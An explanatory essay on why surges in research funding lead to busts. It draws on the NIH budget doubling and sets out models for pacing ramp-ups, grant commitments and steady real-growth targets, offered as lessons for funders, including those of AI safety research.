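# Designing research funding to soften boom and bust

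## How a surge in research money turns into a bust

Boom and bust in research funding is a fast rise in money for a research area, followed by a slowdown or fall that leaves more people and laboratories than the money can support. It can happen with both government agencies and private foundations, because both fund science largely through grants, which research groups apply for and spend over several years. A funder can change its budget from one year to the next, but training a scientist takes most of a decade, and a laboratory building lasts even longer. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, now face this mismatch as their budgets grow. The best-documented case comes from medicine.

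The ramp-up is the period in which a program's budget rises from its old level to its planned new one. Commitments are money a funder has already promised to existing grants for future years. New-award money is what remains of a year's budget for new grants and renewals after the funder has paid that year's commitments. The success rate is the share of applications reviewed in a year that win funding. Real growth is budget growth minus the rise in the cost of doing research.

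### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1997 the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to endorse doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, within five years. Congress then raised the budget by roughly 15 percent a year, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003 (Gomez Diaz 2012, *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). Growth dropped to 3.2 percent in 2004 and 2.0 percent in 2005, and in 2006 the budget shrank for the first time since 1970.

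Inflation made the turn from growth to decline sharper. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used a price index for biomedical research to calculate that the doubling raised real spending by 66 percent. They call this about 12 percent a year, though 66 percent over five years is closer to 11 percent a year when compounded. By 2007, real spending had fallen 10.9 percent from its 2004 peak on the same index, or 6.6 percent when adjusted for consumer prices.

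While the NIH budget was rising, awards grew about as fast as applications. Awards rose from an average of 7,080 a year in 1995–1998 to 10,393 in 2003, and applications rose from 24,355 to 34,710, so the success rate stayed at about 30 percent (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015, *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*). Between 2003 and 2006, NIH cut the number of new awards by a fifth while applications kept rising. By 2006 the success rate had fallen to 19 percent, according to *Research Funding*, an account from inside the agency.

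Applications rose even as the chance of winning fell, partly because laboratory heads who feared losing their funding applied more often. Freeman and Van Reenen report that by 2007 successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. But most of the growth came from an increase in the number of applicants. In *NIH in the Post Doubling Era*, a defense of the agency's record, Elias Zerhouni (2006), then the director of NIH, counted about 19,000 scientists applying in 1998 and expected 34,000 in 2006, while applications per applicant had risen only from 1.2 to 1.4. The doubling had enlarged the profession, which stayed larger after the money stopped growing.

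### Commitments, trainees and fixed costs

NIH pays for most grants in yearly instalments, so a grant awarded in a good year uses up part of the budget for the next three or four. According to Zerhouni, over 80 percent of the budget was already promised to ongoing projects. Money for new awards could come only from grants that were ending, which had started four or five years earlier, and from any increase Congress approved. In 2006 there was no increase, and the grants that were ending dated from years when the budget was smaller. In a simplified example from Gomez Diaz, freezing the budget after three years of 15 percent growth cuts the money for new awards by 44 percent. NIH was so short of money that it cut the promised payments on existing awards by 2.35 percent.

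Grant commitments cannot fully explain this squeeze. If they did, it should ease by itself as the large grants of the peak years end and release their money, as Zerhouni expected. But in 2012 Gomez Diaz described a success rate that was still falling.

Trainees account for much of the rest. Admissions to biomedical doctoral programs rose 23 percent during the doubling, according to Hur and colleagues. A doctorate in these fields takes about five and a half years, and most graduates who want an academic career then spend at least three years as postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), in temporary posts under a senior scientist. A student who enrolled in 2001 would have been ready to apply for an independent grant around 2010. Students tend to choose a doctorate based on the jobs open when they enroll, which are a poor guide to the jobs open when they finish. The extra money also lengthened the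 wait. Hur and colleagues found that postdocs stayed longer in their posts after the increase, with no significant change in how much they published.

Gomez Diaz used a computer simulation of NIH and its workforce to test what would have happened if the agency had trained fewer people. Halving the share of students that each grant supported between 1998 and 2003 improved success rates moderately. But it reduced total research activity, because students and postdocs do much of the work in a laboratory, and it produced the least research per dollar of all the policies tried.

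The remaining cause is fixed costs, such as buildings and permanent staff, which stay the same when income drops. Zerhouni cited an estimate that spending on new research buildings would rise from $3.2 billion in 1990–1997 to $15 billion in 1998–2007. Universities paid for these with their own funds, gifts, state money and loans, and expected grants to cover the running costs. Sampat (2024) notes in *Doubling Down* that they also hired many young researchers on soft money, meaning salaries that depend on winning grants. These buildings and posts gave universities more reason to press their scientists to apply for grants.

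### Why hiring follows the change in the budget

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the career crisis with the accelerator model, which economists developed to describe business investment. A firm that expects to sell more buys extra machines while its sales are growing. Once it has enough, it only replaces the ones that wear out, so investment can collapse even if sales stay level. When the model is applied to research, government spending takes the place of sales, and newly hired researchers take the place of the machines.

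In a simple model, the number of researchers a field hires in a year is the change in its budget divided by the cost of one researcher, plus the number of researchers who leave. Suppose a field has a budget of $100 million and each researcher costs $100,000, so that it employs 1,000 people, and 3 percent leave each year. With a steady budget, it hires 30 people a year. If the budget rises by 15 percent, it hires 180, of whom 150 fill new positions and 30 replace people who left. If the budget then stays at $115 million, hiring falls to about 35, a drop of four-fifths without any budget cut. Even if the budget grew by 5 percent that year instead, hiring would fall by about half, to 92.

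The bust mostly hurts people who have not yet been hired. In the example, the established scientists keep their jobs, but the graduates attracted by the 180 openings find only 35 when they enter the job market. Freeman and Van Reenen describe a similar pattern in American biomedicine, where much of the adjustment fell on postdocs.

On its own, the accelerator predicts a hiring slump but no layoffs. The fall in real spending made things worse. In the example with 1,150 researchers, a real cut of 10.9 percent over three years would leave a budget that supports about 1,025. Because people leave slowly, a complete hiring freeze for those three years would bring the number down only to 1,050, and about 25 researchers would have to be laid off. Something like this happened in NIH's own laboratories, which cut the number of scientists leading research groups by 9 percent.

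### Why gradual growth usually costs less

A program that expands must find and train people, raise pay to attract those who are scarce, and perhaps accept weaker projects because the better ones are not ready. Economists call the costs of expanding adjustment costs, as distinct from the costs of running a larger program. Adjustment costs are convex when they rise more than in proportion to the speed of the change. They are probably convex in research, because a field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend well in a year given its people, organizations and grantmakers, grows slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen add that empirical studies find adjustment costs in research to be substantial compared with those in other kinds of investment.

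The usual way to model this is with a square. Suppose a program is to grow by $100 million, and that adding x million dollars in a single year wastes x²/200 million:

- Growth in one step: 100²/200 = $50 million wasted.
- Growth over five years, at $20 million a year: 5 × 20²/200 = $10 million wasted.

Spreading the same growth over five times as long cuts the waste to a fifth. Slower growth is better whenever the cost is convex, meaning that each increase in the speed of growth adds more cost than the last. The advantage would shrink if the main expense came in one lump, such as a building that is useless until finished.

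Waste has to be weighed against the cost of delay, since slow growth postpones research. The five-year plan funds $200 million less work during the ramp-up than an immediate jump would. If putting off a dollar of research for a year costs 4 cents, the delay costs $8 million, and five years is the cheapest length for the ramp-up. If it costs 25 cents, as it might in an epidemic, the delay costs $50 million. Two years is then the cheapest length, and even an immediate jump is cheaper than five years. Freeman and Van Reenen also say that sharp increases are sometimes preferable to steady growth, though they don't list the cases. A funder who cites urgency should therefore be able to estimate roughly what delay costs.

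The NIH doubling was probably too fast by this standard, but the evidence is indirect. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the rate of increase did not pick up much after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen take this as a sign that the surge achieved less than a gradual rise might have, though they admit that this is hard to determine. Zerhouni, whose agency had spent the money, credited the expansion with opening entirely new fields. Writing two decades later, Sampat calls the effects "mixed, at best" and recommends gradual, sustained increases.

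Gomez Diaz reran his simulation without the doubling. The simulated budget grew by about 8 percent a year and overtook the real one shortly after 2009. Success rates were higher for most of the period, and total hours of research hardly changed, because the workforce was smaller but spent less time writing applications. The simulated budget's catching up depends on the debatable assumption that the doubling used up political support for NIH that would otherwise have kept producing increases. Officials of a federation of biological societies had reached a similar view in 2006 with simpler arithmetic, finding that the budget would soon be where its historic growth rate would have taken it without the doubling.

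### Whether later money repairs a cut

The timing of research money would matter much less if a funder could undo a bust by restoring the budget. The Trump administration's budget request for 2026 prompted researchers to test whether this is possible. According to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), the request would have cut NIH funding by about 40 percent, from roughly $48 billion to $27 billion.

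*The Aftershock*, a 2025 simulation study, follows the consequences to 2050. It uses a system-dynamics model, which represents a system as stocks (here students, postdocs, grant holders and active projects) and the yearly flows between them, so delays at one stage carry through to the next. The model uses 32 data series covering 1995 to 2024 and compares three scenarios: flat funding at the 2025 level, a permanent 40 percent cut, and a 40 percent cut that the government reverses after four years.

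The cut did lasting damage even though it was reversed. The academic workforce, fundamental research and clinical trials all declined, and key outcomes stayed below the flat-funding path after funding was restored. Commercial innovation did not recover by 2050 unless funding rose well above historical levels, and even tripling funding in 2029 left it below the baseline for more than 12 years. The same delays that cause a glut after a surge cause a shortage after a cut, because employers cannot use restored funding to hire scientists who were not trained in the meantime.

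The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The study describes its findings as preliminary, and NIH made no cut close to 40 percent in the years the data cover, so the model is extrapolating well beyond them. According to the *Appendix for The Aftershock*, the counts of students and postdocs cover all of science, engineering and health, a much wider group than the one NIH supports. The study measures innovation partly by approvals of new drugs and devices, which depend on much besides public grants.

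*Mean field game model of the impact of reductions in support* examines the same proposal by modeling researchers as competitors for a shrinking pool of funding. If the pool halves, more than half of them get less than the minimum support they need. A 40 percent cut leaves a large fraction of previously active faculty with little outside funding, whether the cut comes in one year or gradually. Slowing a cut gives people time to find other work, but it does not increase the number the smaller budget can support.

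Congress refused the 40 percent cut and gave NIH $47.2 billion for 2026, according to *John Edward Fogarty* (2026). The administration then asked for a 12 percent cut for 2027. Researchers still felt a squeeze because the number of research project grants fell in both 2025 and 2026, even though NIH spent its full budget each year, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges. Laboratories depend on grants, and a level budget does not guarantee a level number of them.

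A remedy for one cause of a bust can leave the others in place. For example, paying for each grant in full at the start removes commitments from later budgets, but it doesn't solve the problems created by a university's new building.

| Cause | What happens when growth stops | Remedies that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Instalments on earlier grants take most of the budget | Charging all years of a grant to the year of its award (up-front funding); a reserve built up in good years |
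| Trainees who arrive late | People who enrolled during the rise apply for grants after it | A slower ramp-up; a promise of steady real growth; a scheduled reduction over several years when a program ends (a taper) |
| Fixed costs | Buildings and permanent staff cost as much as before | Income from invested capital (an endowment); limits on payments for buildings and administration (overhead) and on grant-paid salaries |

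## Setting the pace of a ramp-up

Slower growth gives universities and trainees time to adjust, but even a slow ramp-up can end with a sharp fall in money for new grants. The size of the fall depends on how the funder spreads its increases over the years and how long its grants last. The funder can calculate both effects before the first increase.

### How commitments magnify a budget change

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, describe an agency that awards only four-year grants and pays each one in four equal yearly instalments. Its commitments in any year are therefore the instalments on the grants of the previous three years. If B(y) is the budget in year y and F(y) is the new-award money, then

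F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

With a steady budget of $10 billion, earlier grants take $7.5 billion and leave $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total, for new awards. Suppose the budget rises by 20 percent, to $12 billion. Earlier grants still cost $7.5 billion, so the whole increase goes to new awards, which rise by 80 percent, from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion.

The general version is the Rule of τ, where τ is the average length of a new grant in years, weighted by the money that goes to each length. In a steady state, new-award money is the budget divided by τ. Any change in the budget falls entirely on new awards, so a budget change of X percent changes new-award money by τ times X percent. The rule holds only for the first change after a steady period, and it fails for very large cuts. With four-year grants, a 25 percent cut leaves nothing for new awards, and after a deeper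 cut the agency cannot pay for the grants it has already made.

According to NIH, 38 percent of its new research project awards in 2004 ran for five years, 27 percent for four and 19 percent for two, with an average of 3.72 years. A 1 percent change in a steady budget would therefore change new-award money by about 3.7 percent. This average counts every award equally, so the true multiplier would be higher if longer grants were also larger.

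Subtracting the equation for one year from the equation for the next gives a form that is more useful for planning:

F(y) = F(y−4) + [B(y) − B(y−1)]

When grants last four years, an agency's money for new awards each year equals the money freed by grants that are ending, plus the change in its budget. Any unevenness in new awards therefore recurs every four years. In an example from Larson and colleagues, a $10 billion budget rises to $12.5 billion for one year and then drops back. New awards double to $5 billion in the year of the increase, fall to zero the next year, return to $2.5 billion for two years, and then repeat the cycle. The agency could avoid this cycle by spending the extra $2.5 billion on one-year grants, which don't commit money from later budgets.

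The same arithmetic applies when a funder moves money between programs. If two equal-sized programs make four-year grants and the funder shifts 10 percent of one program's budget to the other, new awards fall by 40 percent in the first and rise by 40 percent in the second, although total spending stays the same.

### Four ways to double a budget in five years

Larson and colleagues used the model to compare ways of raising a budget from $10 billion in 1998 to $20 billion in 2003 and then holding it there. They found the third plan in the table by hand and the fourth with an optimizer, a program that searched for the budgets with the smallest swings in new awards.

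| Plan | Budget, 1998 to 2003 ($ billion) | Largest yearly rise in new-award money | Largest yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 80% | 31% |
| Equal percentages | 10, 11.5, 13.2, 15.2, 17.4, 20 | 59% | 36% |
| Adjusted by hand | 10, 11, 12.6, 15, 18, 20 | 40% | 25% |
| Optimized | 10, 11.0, 13.5, 16.0, 18.5, 20 | 42% | none |

A budget of $20 billion can support $5 billion of new four-year grants a year. Under the equal-step plan, new awards stay at $4.5 billion a year from 1999 to 2002, then overshoot the supportable level in 2003, reaching $6.5 billion because the last budget step arrives as the large group of 1999 grants ends. With no budget step in 2004, new awards drop back to $4.5 billion. Stretching the plan to ten equal steps of $1 billion would soften the drop, but new awards would still fall by 18 percent at the end.

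The optimized plan raises the budget in an S-shape, with a small first step, three larger ones and a small last one. The first step brings new awards to about $3.5 billion, and the second brings them to $5 billion, where they stay. The last step is small because the grants awarded in 1999 end in 2003 and free up $3.5 billion, so new awards need only another $1.5 billion to reach $5 billion. After that, the grants that expire each year free up exactly enough money to replace them.

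This plan is still hard for laboratories to absorb, because new awards double in two years. The optimizer minimized the average of the largest single rise and the largest single fall, so it treated two 42 percent rises in a row as no worse than one. A funder who cares about hiring would want a measure that also penalizes several steep years in a row.

### Mixing grant lengths

An agency that can't choose an S-shaped path because its legislature sets the budget can still choose how long its grants run. Larson and colleagues kept the equal-step budget and let the optimizer divide each year's new-award money among three-, four- and five-year grants. When the mixing began in 1999, the first year of growth, the largest fall shrank from 31 percent to 2 percent. That year the optimizer put 13 percent of new-award money into three-year grants and 20 percent into five-year grants. Some of the 1999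 money therefore became available again in 2002 and some in 2004, which spread out the 2003 peak.

Mixing that began in 1999 did not reduce the initial 80 percent jump. To reduce it, the agency had to start in 1995, four years before the first increase. Three-year grants awarded in 1995 released money in 1998 that would otherwise have come free in 1999. This raised new awards in the year before the jump and lowered them in the year of the jump, so the largest rise was reduced to 23 percent and the largest fall was 1 percent. Starting in 1996, 1997 or 1998 was little better than starting in 1999, because the grants that ended just before the first increase were mostly awarded in 1995.

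Larson and colleagues think the early start is probably infeasible because agencies rarely foresee a budget increase four years ahead. This objection is weaker for a foundation that decides its own growth. They also found that if an agency can influence both its budget path and its grant lengths from 1999, it can combine the two to keep the largest rise to 36 percent and avoid any fall.

The gain at NIH would have been smaller than these figures suggest, because its grants already varied in length. Mixing also has a drawback for researchers, who tend to plan their work in four-year blocks, according to WGBH's *After the NIH Funding Euphoria Comes the Hangover* (2014). Longer grants increase a funder's commitments, and Cowen's *Long-Term NIH Grants Raise Doubts* notes that such problems had led NIH to drop seven-year awards in the 1970s. Shorter grants require more reviews. A funder supporting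 1,000 projects must review about 250 replacements or renewals a year if grants last four years, and 500 if they last two.

### Planning new awards first

Funders usually set the total budget first, then spend on new awards whatever remains after paying instalments on existing ones. To ramp up without a later fall in new awards, a funder can instead choose a path for new-award money that never declines, then add up the instalments due each year to find the budget it needs.

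Suppose a funder with a steady $10 billion budget wants to double it. It raises new-award money by $0.5 billion a year, from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and then holds it there. In year 3 it needs $13 billion, made up of $4 billion for new awards and instalments of $3.5 billion, $3 billion and $2.5 billion on grants from the previous three years. All amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | New awards ($ billion) | Commitments ($ billion) | Budget ($ billion) |
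|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

The doubling takes eight years. The budget again follows an S-shaped curve, with yearly increases that climb from $0.5 billion to $2 billion and then shrink back to $0.5 billion. New awards never rise by more than 20 percent in a year.

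New awards reach their final level in year 5, but the budget must grow by another $3 billion over the next three years to pay for them, which is easy to overlook. If the funder froze its budget at its year 5 level of $17 billion, new awards would fall by 30 percent in year 6, to $3.5 billion.

The slower ramp also means less research in the meantime. The funder spends $125 billion over the eight years, compared with about $139 billion under the optimized five-year plan. But the largest yearly rise in new awards is less than half as large. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from delaying research.

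### How well the model fits NIH

The simplest test is to put NIH's actual spending into the equation. According to Larson and colleagues, NIH spent $7.7 billion on research project grants in 1998, then $8.6, $10, $11.3, $12.6 and $13.8 billion in the next five years. The middle column below shows what the equation gives for those totals, assuming NIH was in a steady state in 1998. The last column shows the changes Larson and colleagues report.

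| Year | Change in new-award money, model | Change in new-award money, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | +47% | +31% |
| 2000 | +18% | +16% |
| 2001 | −3% | +4% |
| 2002 | 0% | +5% |
| 2003 | +25% | +10% |

The model correctly shows a large jump at the start and a smaller one four years later, but it exaggerates the swings. The actual slump was also milder than in the five-year scenarios, with new-award money rising by 2 percent in 2004 and falling by 5 percent in 2005.

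Several things explain the gap. NIH's budget was already growing before 1998, so the agency did not start from a steady state, and after 2003 the budget's growth slowed before it stopped. NIH's grants also varied in length, and the agency made awards larger during the rise and smaller a few years later, which kept the number of awards steadier. Even so, the number of new and renewed R01 grants, the standard NIH award for one scientist's project, fell by 20 percent in the three years after the doubling.

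In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, ran a similar four-year model over a longer period and adjusted it for inflation. The model matched the number of awards well in most years, including small ups and downs. The largest errors came between 2000 and 2006. In the middle of the doubling, many institutes had started large team projects that often cost several million dollars each, so the extra money produced fewer awards than the model predicted. The model is therefore least accurate during and just after a fast ramp-up, when planners most need it, because funders support different kinds of projects when money is plentiful.

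Funding for an individual program can swing more than a whole agency's budget. At the National Institute on Aging, a part of NIH, money for new and renewed grants rose by 60 percent in 1999, from $81.6 million to $130.9 million. It then rose by 3 percent in 2000 and 13 percent in 2001, and fell by 11 percent in 2002, while NIH's total budget was still growing fast. In 2003 it rose by 19 percent. A funder that concentrates on one field is likely to see swings like those of a single institute.

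The assumption that agencies always pay their commitments in full can also fail when budgets are cut. Larson and colleagues predicted that a planned 7.8 percent cut in 2013, part of an across-the-board reduction in US federal spending called the sequester, would reduce new awards by 31 percent. According to WGBH, NIH made fewer grants that year, but it also took the unusual step of shrinking grants it had already approved. This protects new applicants, but current grant holders can no longer rely on the sums they were promised.

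The arithmetic can provide a useful warning despite its errors. Two years before the doubling ended, Science's *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends* (2001) reported that the number of grants might stop growing in 2002, because NIH had committed most of that year's budget to existing grants.

### Applicants, trainees and quality

The equation covers money but not the number of applicants, so the success rate can fall even if the number of awards holds steady. If applications kept growing by 5 percent a year for three years after awards stopped growing, a success rate of 30 percent would fall to 26 percent. Berg found that applications to NIH grew especially fast just after the doubling ended. How applicants respond to budget changes is hard to forecast. Berg's formula for applications, which used the budgets of the previous two years, predicted a surge from 2022 that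 did not happen.

In principle, poor prospects should drive people out of a field until the number of researchers matches the number of jobs. Gomez Diaz and colleagues point out that this correction was weak in American biomedicine, because laboratories could replace those who left with students and postdocs from abroad. They worry that the strongest researchers leave first, since those researchers can change careers most easily.

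The equation also doesn't specify who gets the new money. Larson and colleagues suggest that established scientists took most of it in 1999, because no additional newcomers were yet ready to compete. The average age of scientists winning their first R01 grant then jumped by two years. That average also rose over the longer term, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend favoring younger scientists in future increases, which a funder could do by reserving part of each step for first-time applicants.

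A smooth path for new awards spreads out the slump in hiring but does not prevent it. Suppose, as in the earlier accelerator example, that each researcher costs $100,000 and 3 percent leave each year. Under the five-year equal-step plan, hiring falls 76 percent, from 25,400 people in the last year of growth to 6,000 the year after. Under the eight-year plan, hiring peaks at 24,500 in year 5 and then declines to 20,100, 15,550, 10,850 and 6,000. Students see demand shrink over four years instead of one, but even that is too short a warning for doctoral students who have just enrolled, so the funder would do better to publish the whole path at the start.

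Finally, the model treats every dollar of new awards as equally productive. Whether that is true depends on how fast the funder is growing, and the funder can check during the ramp-up.

### Signs that a ramp is too fast

The success rate is a poor early warning, since at NIH it held steady until the growth had ended. The cost of each project is more informative, because it can rise as soon as trained people become scarce. At the National Institute on Aging, award money rose 60 percent in 1999 but paid for only 7 percent more awards, 398 compared with 373. Money per award rose from about $219,000 in 1998 to $329,000 in 1999 and $389,000 in 2003, an increase of 78 percent in five years. The cost of biomedical research rose by roughly 20 percent over the same period, judging by the gap between NIH's nominal and real growth. Some of the difference may have bought larger or better projects, because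 NIH deliberately raised grant sizes. A funder should therefore ask what the extra money per project has paid for before treating it as waste.

Quality at the margin means the quality of the last projects that a funder adds. The best evidence comes from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, an economic stimulus law that unexpectedly gave NIH about $9 billion over two years. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared projects funded by the stimulus with projects funded from NIH's regular budget. The regular projects were of higher quality on average, judged by the number of publications per project and their impact. Some decline is to be expected when a funder has more money, because it must go further down its ranked list of applications, but a steep decline is a danger.

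*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* is more reassuring, finding that the average citation impact of a laboratory's papers hardly changed as its funding rose. The two findings are compatible because giving more money to a laboratory that already does good work is different from funding an application that would otherwise have been rejected. A fast ramp-up usually involves both, so funders should track quality separately for larger grants and for additional ones.

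If laboratories still have vacancies many months after their grants begin, money is arriving faster than people, and another increase will mostly lengthen searches or raise salaries. But a lack of vacancies is only weak evidence that the pace is manageable. NIH-funded laboratories filled their junior posts while the agency's budget doubled, with the largest increase among postdocs born overseas. Vacancies for senior researchers and experienced managers are a better guide, because laboratories cannot quickly fill those posts with new graduates.

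A rush of spending at the end of the budget year is another bad sign, since it suggests that staff are approving grants to meet a deadline. NIH must by law spend nearly all its money in the year it receives it. The stimulus also had a deadline, and GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that NIH planned to award its remaining stimulus research money by the end of the 2010 fiscal year. One way to meet such a deadline is to fund applications already on file. By April 2010, NIH's infectious disease institute had put 69 percent of its stimulus money into existing applications that NIH had not previously funded, compared with 31 percent at its cancer institute. Such applications have already been reviewed, so funding them in a hurry is probably safer than funding projects devised to use the money.

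### Checkpoints that slow the rise

Freeman and Van Reenen advise funders to aim for a level of research they can sustain, instead of a target such as doubling the budget by a set date. A funder could apply this by making each increase depend on a checkpoint, a review against limits it wrote down before the ramp-up began. Setting limits early matters because program staff and grant holders both gain from further growth, and during a boom they can usually find a reason to continue. The limits below are illustrative, and each funder would need to set its own based on several years of ordinary operation.

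| Sign | What to measure each year | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost per project | Money per award, compared with research prices | Grows more than 3 percentage points faster than prices, without a planned change in project size |
| Falling quality | Review scores of the lowest-ranked tenth of funded projects | Average falls below a score fixed before the ramp |
| Unfilled posts | Senior posts still vacant six months after a grant begins | More than 15% |
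| Year-end rush | Share of new-award money approved in the last quarter | More than 40% |

Review scores are a rough measure of quality, but publications appear too late to guide next year's budget. The scores are useful only if reviewers apply the same standard each round, so the funder could include some older proposals in each round and check whether their scores change. One breach might require a written explanation, and two would hold new-award money at its current level for a year.

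A checkpoint should hold new awards steady and let the budget continue to rise. Suppose the funder in the eight-year plan sees two breaches in year 3, when new awards are $4 billion and the budget is $13 billion. Keeping new awards at $4 billion in year 4 requires a budget of $14.5 billion. The funder can then resume the planned increases in year 5 and reach the $20 billion budget one year late, without any fall in new awards. If it instead freezes the budget at $13 billion, new awards drop 38 percent to $2.5 billion, which is the kind of bust the plan was meant to avoid.

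Before each increase, the funder should also check whether it can afford to keep new awards at the new level. With four-year grants, holding new awards steady eventually requires an annual budget four times their yearly total. If new awards reach $4 billion in year 3 and stay there, the budget must still grow from $13 billion that year to $16 billion in year 6. A funder that can count on only $16 billion should therefore stop raising new awards in year 3, even though its budget will grow by another $3 billion.

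## Promising steady growth after inflation

Laboratories deciding whether to hire need to know how much funding to expect after a ramp-up as well as during it. A funder can tell them by setting a real growth target, which is a promise to raise its budget each year by a fixed percentage on top of the rise in research costs. If costs rise by 2.7 percent and the target is 3 percent, the budget must grow by 5.8 percent (1.027 × 1.03 ≈ 1.058).

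A pledge to double a budget fixes a size and a date, so nobody knows what to expect the year after, and inflation erodes part of the increase if the pledge is not adjusted for it. A growth target has no final year, but it does harm if the funder breaks it. If grants last four years and their instalments rise with costs, money for new awards falls by 1 − 1/(1+g)³ when real growth at a rate g stops. That is a fall of 8 percent after growth of 3 percent a year, 18 percent after 7 percent and 34 percent after 15 percent.

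Hiring falls further when real growth stops. In the earlier accelerator example, 3 percent of 1,000 researchers leave each year. Real growth of 3 percent produces 60 openings a year, and stopping it cuts them to about 31. A funder that must end its promise can soften this by lowering the growth rate one percentage point a year. Openings then fall from 60 to 52, then 42, then 32.

### Choosing a price index

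NIH measures inflation with the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which covers researchers' pay, supplies and equipment. Budget figures in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) imply that this index rose by about 3.4 percent a year from 1998 to 2012 and 2.6 percent a year from 2012 to 2024.

Part of that slowdown came from a change in policy. According to *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*, the biomedical index rose faster than prices in the whole economy until 2012, then slowed to the same rate after the government lowered the cap on the salaries that NIH grants could pay. A large funder can therefore influence the index it uses to set its own budget. It can also push the index up if it increases funding so fast that researchers' pay rises, and a promise tied to that pay then commits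 it to further increases.

An index of prices across the economy avoids this problem but may understate how fast research costs rise. If it understates them by one percentage point a year, a budget promised 3 percent real growth gets only 2 percent, and after ten years it is 9 percent smaller than laboratories expected. A funder that dominates a small field could use an index of pay for similar workers outside the field, since its grants barely affect their pay. The funder should name its index at the start, or it will be tempted to switch to the cheapest one later.

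### American proposals

Most proposals for steady growth at NIH call for increases of a few percent above inflation, similar to the agency's growth before its budget doubled. NIH's real growth averaged 3.7 percent a year between 1971 and 1997, according to a 2014 *Presentation to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* by the senior biologists Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus.

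Proposals for "sustained" and "predictable" growth differ in how much growth they request. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, asked for 2.9 percent above inflation in *NIH Appropriations & Grant Trends* (2019). The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research, a coalition that lobbies for NIH, asks for 6 percent above inflation in *The Ad Hoc Group Fiscal Year 2027 Recommendation* (2026), the top of the 4 to 6 percent range recommended by the many experts it cites. In December 2025 ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposed that NIH's budget grow at least as fast as nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation.

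| Proposal | Yearly growth before inflation | Yearly growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| FASEB, for 2020 | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| Ad Hoc Group, for 2027 | about 8.7% | 6% |
| ITIF, at the 2024 rate of GDP growth | about 5% | about 2.2%, if research costs rise by 2.7% |

At 6 percent, real spending doubles in 12 years, and at 2.2 percent in about 32. The Ad Hoc Group also makes a new request each year rather than proposing a multi-year path. It asked for $51.3 billion for 2026, and after Congress provided much less, the group asked for $51.3 billion again for 2027. A laboratory could not use these requests to predict its funding.

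Tying research budgets to GDP limits how much the promise can eventually cost. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned that if research kept growing at its current pace, there would soon be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", as *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* recounts. A budget that grows as fast as the economy takes a constant share of it and can do so indefinitely. One that grows by 7 percent a year while the economy grows by 5 percent doubles its share in 37 years. But a GDP link would also slow or reverse budget growth in a recession, as in 2009, when US nominal GDP shrank. Using average GDP growth over the previous five or ten years would smooth out most of this effect.

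Other proposals concern how far ahead the government plans. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Alberts and colleagues asked Congress and the executive branch to publish a nonbinding five-year budget projection for research and update it every year. They set no growth rate. In *Toward a Sustainable Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2015), Pickett and colleagues compared earlier reports on the biomedical workforce and found broad agreement that funding should be predictable. A five-year projection would help a laboratory head decide whether to hire a postdoc, but it would be less useful to a new doctoral student, who will not compete for an independent grant for eight years or more.

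Sampat was responding to a new call to double NIH's budget to nearly $100 billion. With inflation of 2.7 percent, a budget that grew 3 percent a year in real terms would reach that figure in a little over 12 years.

### Berg's model of success rates

Advocates of steady growth often rely on a model by Jeremy Berg, whose simulation of NIH awards appeared earlier. Berg wanted to predict the success rate from the budget alone, because NIH publishes the number of applications only after the year ends. But across the years he studied, the success rate tended to be lower when the budget was higher, even after adjusting for inflation (a correlation of −0.49). The budget divided by the number of applications matched the success rate much better (a correlation of +0.89).

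The model therefore has two parts. One is the simulation of awards. The other predicts applications from the inflation-adjusted budgets of the two previous years:

A(y) = c₁B(y−1) + c₂B(y−2) + c₃

Berg expected c₁ to be negative and c₂ positive, and fitted all three numbers to past data. Rearranging the formula makes the idea clearer:

A(y) = (c₁ + c₂)B(y−2) + c₁[B(y−1) − B(y−2)] + c₃

If c₂ is the larger of the two, a bigger budget eventually brings more applications, because the people whose training it funded begin to apply. Applications also jump when growth slows, since c₁ is negative. Dividing predicted awards by predicted applications gives the success rate.

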